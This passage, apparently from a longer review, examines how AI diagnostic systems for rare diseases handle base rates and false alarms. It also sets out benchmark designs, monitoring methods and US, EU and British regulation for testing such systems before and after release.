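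The same expert system produced the training and test patients, which probably improved the results. All 6,271 test conversations involved a rare disease, so the test did not measure the false positive rate for people with ordinary illnesses. The small model learned only from rare cases and cannot suggest a cold, so the larger model has to reject unsuitable suggestions using its own estimate of the base rates. Schumacher and colleagues propose using RareScale after treatment for a common condition has failed, when a rare disease is more likely, but they did not test this.

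### Screening for any rare disease

A system can also estimate the chance that a patient has any rare disease before trying to name one. This suits a first visit, when many diseases that are each unlikely may together justify a referral. In *RareAlert*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten language models score each patient's risk from age, sex, medical history and a physical examination. They trained a second program to combine the scores, then trained a single model to reproduce the combined score.

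RareAlert later became the first stage of RareLens, a larger system that also names diseases and recommends treatment. Chen and colleagues report that RareAlert flagged 77.8% of patients with a rare disease and 6.5% of the others in 31,505 test cases. The RareAlert and RareLens papers give identical figures, although they describe models of different sizes and slightly different datasets, so the figures should count as one result.

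In that test, 82% of the alerts were right, but 27% of the patients had a rare disease. If the detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 patients in other settings would produce these alerts:

| Patients with a rare disease | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2,101 | 475 | 82% |
| 1% | 78 | 644 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 649 | 1% |

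Even an 11% share could be worthwhile if an alert only prompts a doctor to reread the record, but much less so if it leads straight to expensive testing.

The false alarm rate may also be higher elsewhere. In a separate test with 371 rare cases and 916 others, RareLens flagged 78.4% of the rare ones. The range of overall accuracy that Chen and colleagues report implies that it also flagged 15% to 24% of the others. At those rates, a clinic where 1% of patients had a rare disease would get roughly 20 to 30 false alerts for every correct one.

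RareLens raised the share of rare cases that doctors recognised in this test from 36.9% to 56.9%, while their false alarm rate hardly changed.

The source of the cases is another reason for caution about the main result. The researchers found published case reports by searching for the names of rare diseases, and took further cases from American hospital records. If most of the rare cases came from the reports and most of the others from hospital records, the model could have learned to recognise how case reports are written. The researchers used a language model to put every case into the same format, but this may not have removed every clue to its source.

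### Supplying the local base rate

If a model's scores are well calibrated for one group of patients, a program can adjust them for another without retraining the model:

local odds = model's odds × (local prior odds / prior odds in the training data)

Suppose RareAlert gives a patient an 80% risk. About 27% of the patients in its data had a rare disease. In a clinic where only 1% do, the same evidence gives a risk of about 10%. This adjustment assumes that each finding is as strong a clue in the clinic as it was in the data, which isn't always true.

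In MoBayes, the clinic would only have to replace the priors. Kesmen and colleagues tried a limited version by using priors for each patient's age group and sex, which raised the number of correct diagnoses from 35 to 37 out of 50. They also propose replacing the tables to suit a new population but did not test this with real clinics. Schumacher and colleagues likewise only propose using an expert system designed for a particular place. Describing the setting in a prompt is easier and moved Claude's answers in the right direction in the radiology experiment, but it doesn't let a clinic check or correct the base rate the model uses.

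### What the doctor and the patient see

A single ranked list can't show both which disease is most likely and which one most needs checking, so a program could display two lists. For the patient with the headache, the first would contain migraine and tension headache. The second would contain the bleed, with its probability of 0.4% and the question that could settle whether it is present, which is whether the pain peaked within a minute. The second list should include a disease only if its probability is above the action threshold for the suggested step, because otherwise it would grow to include every dangerous cause of headache.

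None of the four systems presents its results as two lists, so this format is only a proposal. RareScale comes closest, because its larger model evaluates its own list and the rare suggestions separately before merging them. Two lists may work better for doctors than for patients. In the British study of chatbot users, participants were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct suggestions, and some patients might mistake a list of dangerous diseases for a list of likely ones.

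Patients may find a count of people easier to understand than a percentage. A program could tell a patient with a headache, "Of 1,000 people with a headache like yours, about 4 have bleeding around the brain and 996 do not." The program's makers have to decide which 1,000 people that sentence describes, whereas they could report a confidence score of 0.9 without deciding. If the program mentions several diseases, it should use the same total for each, because people can easily misjudge which is larger, 1 in 250 or 3 in 1,000. If the evidence supports only a range, the program can say "between 1 and 10 in 1,000".

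The earlier experiment comparing counts with odds measured how well students calculated, not whether patients felt less worried or made better choices. The studies of these four systems did not test how to word risks for patients either. MoBayes calculates the necessary probabilities, but its language model is instructed not to mention them when it questions the patient.

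## Which tests would catch these faults before release?

Developers usually compare diagnostic systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of cases with known answers. Most of the rare-disease benchmarks described so far either leave out ordinary patients, so they can't measure false alarms, or include too few, so they understate how much false alarms matter.

Suppose a system flags 80% of patients who have a rare disease and 5% of everyone else. This is how it would do on 10,000 cases:

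| | Half the cases are rare | 1 case in 1,000 is rare |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | 4,000 | 8 |
| False alerts | 250 | 500 |
| Positive predictive value | 94% | 1.6% |
| Overall accuracy | 87.5% | 95% |

The same system is more accurate in the second column, even though nearly all its alerts there are wrong. A system that never raised an alert would be 99.9% accurate there.

Many papers report the AUC instead, which is the chance that a system gives a higher risk to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. The AUC doesn't depend on the case mix, so it would be the same in both columns. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) points out that the AUC also doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities are. A system that overstated everyone's odds tenfold would rank patients in the same order and so have the same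 AUC.

Developers can misread such figures. In their January 2026 paper on RareAlert, Chen and colleagues take the system's high positive predictive value as a sign that it would limit unnecessary investigations. But that value would fall from 82% to about 11% in a clinic where 1% of patients had a rare disease.

The case mix also affects the choice of alert threshold. Chen and colleagues used the Youden index, which picks the threshold with the largest gap between the detection rate and the false alarm rate. This minimises total harm only if

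harm of a miss / harm of a false alarm = patients without the disease / patients with it

The Youden threshold is right for a test set where 27% of cases are rare if a miss is 2.7 times as bad as a false alarm, but in a clinic where 1% are rare, a miss would have to be 99 times as bad. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinics adapt the threshold to their own resources.

### Reweighting results to the expected case mix

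Developers can recalculate benchmark results for the patients they expect to serve. Flores and colleagues do this by giving each test case a weight:

weight = expected share of cases of this kind / their share of the test set

If half of the 1,000 cases in a test set have a disease that will affect 1 in 1,000 of the system's users, each case with the disease gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002, and each other case gets 0.999/0.5, or 1.998. The 400 correct alerts then count as 0.8 and the 25 false alerts as about 50, so the positive predictive value is 1.6%, as in the table.

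If the system gives probabilities, developers need to adjust them in the same way before comparing them with an action threshold. To do this, they need to know the base rate the system started from. For a program trained on labelled patients, this is the mix of diseases in the training data, as *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) explains. A general-purpose language model has no such set of labelled patients, so developers would have to estimate the base rate from its answers.

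Reweighted results can also show whether the alerts do more good than harm. If t is the action threshold for whatever an alert leads to, then

net benefit = correct alerts − false alerts × t / (1 − t)

If a system raises 8 correct alerts and 500 false ones among 10,000 patients, its net benefit is about 3 at a threshold of 1%. At 3%, the threshold for many of NICE's urgent cancer referrals, its net benefit is about −7 and the clinic would be better off without it. Flores and colleagues use a version of net benefit that gives credit for patients the system correctly does not flag, and this version ranks systems in the same order.

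Often nobody knows the future case mix exactly. For the system above, the positive predictive value would be 14% if 1 user in 100 had the disease and 0.16% if 1 in 10,000 did. Flores and colleagues recommend averaging a system's performance over the plausible range instead of choosing one figure.

Reweighting can't make up for a shortage of ordinary cases, though. If the system had raised no false alarms in the 500 cases without the disease, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.6%. With a detection rate of 80% and a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the positive predictive value could then range from 12% to 100%.

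### When the disease looks different in the clinic

The calculation assumes that people with the disease have the same findings at the same rates in the test set and in the clinic, and that people without it do too. Flores and colleagues consider this reasonable in many clinical settings, because diseases cause the findings and only the prevalence of each disease changes.

*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains why it often fails. In the paper's hypothetical example, a family doctor reads two studies of a test for bacterial infection. One compared 40 infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and the other tested the general population.

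| | Hospital study | Population study |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people who test positive | 97% | 72% |
| Uninfected people who test positive | 3% | 8% |
| Positive predictive value if 10% are infected | 78% | 50% |

Both predictive values use the same base rate, so reweighting could not turn one into the other. The hospital study made the test look better because it included few borderline cases. Its infected patients were clearly ill, and its other patients had come in for bone and joint problems.

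The effect also occurs in real data. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a study of an exercise test for heart disease, in which a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 17.0 for people with lower blood pressure and 3.8 for those with higher.

Rare-disease benchmarks are vulnerable to this problem when their rare cases come from published reports and their other cases from ordinary hospital records. Doctors tend to publish cases with a clear diagnosis, so the benchmark probably overstates how often a system would recognise the disease early on. It could either understate or overstate the false alarm rate. Comparison patients with unrelated conditions make the rate look too low, but a test developed on hospital patients usually raises fewer false alarms in general practice, where fewer people have something similar to the disease.

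*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* creates new case mixes by drawing repeatedly from the same test cases. This can show how well a correction works when only the frequency of each condition changes, but checking whether that assumption holds requires cases from the intended clinic.

### A programme of tests

Developers need several tests to catch all the faults described so far, and they should report each result separately, because a system could pass a test for misses by flagging everyone or a test for false alarms by flagging no one.

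| Test | What it measures | Data it needs | Fault it finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consecutive ordinary cases | False alarms | Everyone who used a clinic or app over some period, with follow-up | Rare diseases suggested without good evidence |
| Enriched rare-disease set | Misses | Confirmed cases, with records cut off at an early visit | Diseases the system doesn't know or ranks too low |
| Pairs that differ in an irrelevant detail | Effect of noise | Matched cases, plus reworded copies | Spurious associations |
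| Pairs that differ in a relevant detail | Effect of evidence | Matched cases with different correct diagnoses | Sticking to the usual diagnosis |
| One case in several stated settings | Use of base rates | Cases and a known base rate for each setting | The wrong prior, or no change of prior |
| Calibration by prevalence band | Accuracy of probabilities | Stated probabilities and confirmed diagnoses | Inflated risks of rare diseases |
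| Invented diseases | Response to false information | New made-up names mixed with real, obscure ones | Accepting a hoax or rejecting a real disease |
| Conversations with lay users | What people conclude and do | Volunteers with real complaints | Information lost between system and user |

### How many ordinary cases?

"Consecutive" means that the researchers include every patient who turns up, rather than choosing interesting ones. They need many patients, because even a low false alarm rate matters when a disease is rare. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a system detects 80% of cases but also flags 1 in 10,000 people without the disease, only 44% of its alerts are right.

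Suppose the true rate of false alerts is r. The chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below r, researchers need enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≈ 3 / r

Under the rule of three, a system must handle about 30,000 cases without a false alert to show that false alerts occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Researchers need about 47,000 cases in total to reach the same conclusion if the system raises one false alert, and about 63,000 if it raises two.

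A good system can easily fail this test. A system with a true false-alert rate of 1 in 20,000 would have only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 cases without a false alert. Even at 1 in 100,000, the chance would be 74%. Developers should therefore plan to test more than the minimum number of cases and decide in advance how many false alerts they will accept.

Running 1,000 cases 30 times each shows how much the system's answers vary, but the sample still contains only 1,000 patients, so this can't replace a larger sample. Researchers should also count false alerts for all rare diseases together. If a system covered 500 rare diseases and raised a false alert for each in 1 case in 10,000, up to 5% of its users would get one.

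Checking the alerts is difficult because some that look false may be early warnings of a disease the patient's doctors have not yet diagnosed. Specialists could review every flagged patient and follow them for a year or longer. They should also examine a random sample of patients without alerts to look for missed cases.

### Building the rare-disease set

A disease that affects 1 person in 10,000 would appear in only about three of 30,000 ordinary patients. Researchers therefore need a separate set of confirmed cases to measure how often a system misses the disease. If the system finds 8 of 10 patients with the disease, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

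A test set with only rare cases, like that of Eiz AlDin and colleagues, is suitable for this, as long as nobody uses the score as evidence about false alarms. The set would be more useful if it also included patients whom doctors suspected of having a rare disease but who had something else, since a system is most likely to flag these patients wrongly.

The records used to test a system should stop at the point where it would give its advice. When Chen and colleagues evaluated RareLens, it ranked the right disease first in 65.5% of cases using information from a first visit, and in 88.4% when it also had later test results. Some of those results presumably confirmed the disease, so the higher figure is little evidence of whether the system would have prompted anyone to order the tests.

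Developers should also test the whole sequence of decisions, because a separate score for each stage doesn't show how errors accumulate. RareLens flagged 78.4% of the 371 rare cases in a separate test, but by the end of the first diagnostic stage it was still right in only 52.3%. It got every stage right, from the first alert to the prognosis, in 21.3% of cases, compared with 0.8% for doctors without its help.

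### Changing one detail

Two cases that differ in a single detail can show what a system is responding to. The diagnosis should change if the detail is decisive, but not if it is irrelevant, such as an aunt's parrot.

For decisive details, MedEinst provides a useful measure. Chen and colleagues call it the bias trap rate:

bias trap rate = pairs where the model repeats the first diagnosis when it is no longer right / pairs where it got the first case right

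A test can separate this fault from a lack of knowledge about the disease by counting only pairs in which the model got the first case right. Four doctors checked 1,500 of the MedEinst pairs and accepted 96.1% of them.

*MamaBench* (2026) applies the same idea to the health of mothers and children. Experts wrote each case individually and made the smallest change that would alter the diagnosis. They could replace a symptom, make one more severe, change its timing, alter a risk factor or add another illness.

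MedEinst doesn't test whether a model uses base rates. It deliberately uses cases in which the two leading diseases are almost equally probable to start with, so that the model has to rely on the evidence. A system that ignored base rates completely could therefore score well on it.

Tests that vary irrelevant details need a control, because any change in wording may change a model's answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 exam cases, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1%. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

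One method is to reword each case by about as much as the tested change does, then check whether the tested change has a larger effect than the rewording. When this was applied to an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. The method can still detect real bias, as it did when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

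A system that changes one diagnosis in seven because of rewording has a serious fault, even if it treats men and women alike. Developers should report how often rewording changes the diagnosis, as well as any difference between men and women. Where possible, they should also record the probability the system gives each diagnosis, because a fall from 95% to 85% can matter to a patient even if the same disease still ranks first.

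### Changing the base rate

The opposite kind of pair keeps every finding the same and changes only where the patient is. Unlike in the radiology experiment by Fukushima and colleagues, researchers should supply a base rate, ask for probabilities and check the size of the change:

new odds / old odds = new prior odds / old prior odds

Suppose a model gives a patient a 1% chance of a disease when the base rate is 1 in 10,000. If the base rate rises to 1 in 100 and each finding is equally strong evidence in both settings, the chance should rise to about 50%. A model that goes from 1% to 5% has moved in the right direction but has multiplied the odds by about 5 instead of about 100.

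Researchers should then run the same cases with a description of the setting, such as a family practice or a specialist clinic, instead of stated base rates. If a model handles the stated rates well but not the descriptions, the remedy is to give it the clinic's base rates.

Calibration also needs a separate check for rare diseases. Suppose a system makes 10,000 predictions. In 1,000 of them, it gives a 5% chance of a rare disease that only 0.5% of those patients have. The other 9,000 are about common diseases and are perfectly calibrated. The average calibration error is 0.45 percentage points, even though the system overstates the risk of the rare disease tenfold. Testers could find this error by grouping diseases by base rate and comparing expected with actual cases in each group.

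These groups have to be large. Of 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, about 10 should have the disease, but a count of 10 is compatible with a true risk between 0.5% and 1.8%. But Flores and colleagues point out that a system needs to be well calibrated only around the action threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the decision is the same whether a patient's risk is 40% or 60%. The system has to be well calibrated over a wider range around the threshold when the case mix is uncertain.

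### Fake diseases and real people

Developers need to invent new diseases and keep the names private, because bixonimania is too well known. They should mix the fake diseases with real ones known from only a few patients, and report both how often the system accepts a fake and how often it rejects a real disease. If a system accepts none of 300 unrelated fakes, the rule of three puts its acceptance rate for fakes below 1%, with 95% confidence.

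Some faults appear only when people use the system, as in the British experiment by Bean and colleagues. A trial before release should therefore recruit people with real complaints, most of them minor, and randomly assign them to the system or to whatever they would normally use. Researchers would then ask each person what they think is wrong and what they plan to do, and follow up to learn what happened. They would give equal weight to the number of healthy people who come away believing they probably have a rare disease and the number of sick people who stay at home.

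### Marking the answers

How researchers mark a list of diagnoses can matter as much as which cases they use. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 29 cases from a medical manual. The models first chose every disease that belonged on the list of possible diagnoses, then selected tests, named the final diagnosis and planned treatment. An answer counted as fully correct only if it included all the right options and no wrong ones.

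By that standard, models often failed more than 80% of the questions about possible diagnoses. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reported that every model did, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.

The figure includes lists with only one mistake, which could still be useful to a doctor. If a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time (0.85¹⁰) and fail about 80% of the questions. Accuracy across all types of question in Rao's study was between 81% and 90%.

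Rao and colleagues estimated that models were about 21 percentage points less accurate on the list of possible diagnoses than on the final diagnosis, after allowing for other factors. They conclude that models settle on one answer too soon. But their marking rule fails lists that are too long as well as lists that are too short, so the failure rate doesn't show whether a model missed meningitis or added an improbable rare disease. The researchers also left optional reasoning settings off, and the cases are public, so they may have been in the models' training data.

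Rao and colleagues combined the five types of question into a single score meant to reward balanced performance. It ranked the models in almost the same order as ordinary accuracy did (a correlation of 0.98). Separate counts of dangerous diseases missed, likely diseases missed, and rare diseases suggested without supporting evidence would be more useful for choosing a safe system.

*A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, September 2026) sets out a marking scheme that takes base rates into account. It scores several aspects of an answer from 1 to 5. To get full marks for a list of possible diagnoses, a model must give proportionate weight to how plausible each disease was beforehand and to dangerous alternatives. When a case presents evidence in stages, full marks also require that the model neither neglect base rates nor count related findings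 twice.

The scheme scores a list on the evidence available at the time, so a model doesn't lose marks just because a disease it sensibly ranked fourth turned out to be the cause. Most benchmarks would penalize the model for following base rates in this way.

Jiang and colleagues also propose a separate warning for dangerous errors, which good marks elsewhere cannot cancel. It covers harmful recommendations, missing safety advice and delays in sending someone to hospital. An unnecessary scare about a rare disease would not normally trigger it, so the warning is better at catching misses than false alarms. Test writers could correct this by listing harmful over-investigation as a hazard.

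Nobody has yet shown that different markers would give the same scores under this scheme. Jiang and colleagues note that even trained examiners reached only fair to good agreement when using a related scheme for medical trainees. They also acknowledge that the score for one case can't establish calibration, which requires many cases with known outcomes. Human markers could not easily read 30,000 answers, so a second model might mark them first, provided that doctors check a sample of its marks.

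### From silent running to monitoring

In silent running, a system analyses real patients as they arrive, but neither doctors nor patients see its output. This is the safest way to measure false alarms in the real mix of cases. Ten clinics that each saw 100 patients a day would supply 30,000 cases in 30 working days, though confirming the diagnoses would take much longer.

Silent running, which hides a program's output from doctors and patients, works well for a program that reads medical records. It doesn't work for a chatbot that interviews patients, because they have to see its questions. Silent running also can't show how people would react to an alert. A doctor might ignore a correct alert, or order a scan because of a false one.

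Staged release can measure those reactions. The developer gives the system to a few clinics or a small share of users, compares them with people who don't have it yet, and expands only if the results are acceptable. The early stages include too few people to rule out rare harms. If 10,000 people use the system and none suffers a certain kind of serious harm, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 people among a million users.

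Monitoring continues after full release, because the case mix and the software can change. RareLens sends some of its work to outside language models, and Chen and colleagues warn that changes in those models could alter its performance. Developers can detect some of these changes by rerunning a fixed, private set of cases after every update.

A change in the case mix is harder to detect. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares how common each diagnosis was before and after a given date. If the base rates have changed, developers can adjust the probabilities or the alert threshold without retraining the model. But the test needs confirmed diagnoses, which are scarce and slow to arrive.

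Some methods estimate the new base rate from the system's output alone, using the detection and false alarm rates measured earlier:

base rate = (share of patients flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

For rare diseases, this estimate of the base rate is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose the system that flags 80% of rare cases and 5% of others is used in a clinic where 1 patient in 1,000 has the disease. If its false alarm rate rises to 5.5%, it will flag about 5.57% of patients. The formula then gives a base rate of 0.77%, almost eight times the true rate. A developer who trusted that estimate would raise the estimated risk for every patient, when only the false alarm rate had changed.

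Misses are the hardest errors to monitor, because a patient without an alert may not have any further tests. To find them, the developer can start with patients whom a specialist clinic has diagnosed with a rare disease, then check whether the system assessed them earlier and what it recommended.

### What regulators ask for

In the United States, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats software intended for diagnosis as a medical device. A 2016 amendment can exempt software that advises health professionals if those professionals can independently review the reasons for its recommendations and the software doesn't analyse medical images or signals. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. For AI that counts as a device, the Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients.

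The European Union's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires an outside body to assess most diagnostic software. The maker has to provide clinical evidence, state the limits of the software's accuracy and monitor the software after release. The AI Act of 2024 adds requirements for this software, including test data suited to the people and setting the software is intended for. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying those added requirements.

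In Great Britain, diagnostic software falls under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Amendments that took effect in June 2025 strengthened the rules on monitoring devices after sale and reporting serious incidents.

All three systems depend heavily on what the maker intends the product to do. A general-purpose chatbot may fall outside the device rules if its maker states that it is not for diagnosis, even when many people ask it about their symptoms.

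None of these laws sets a maximum rate of false alarms about rare diseases or requires a minimum number of ordinary cases. Their general demands for accuracy and representative data could cover the problem, but only if the assessor asks about the case mix. Otherwise, a maker could test a product on a group in which half the patients were ill and report a positive predictive value of 94%, even though 98% of the product's alerts would be wrong in a clinic.
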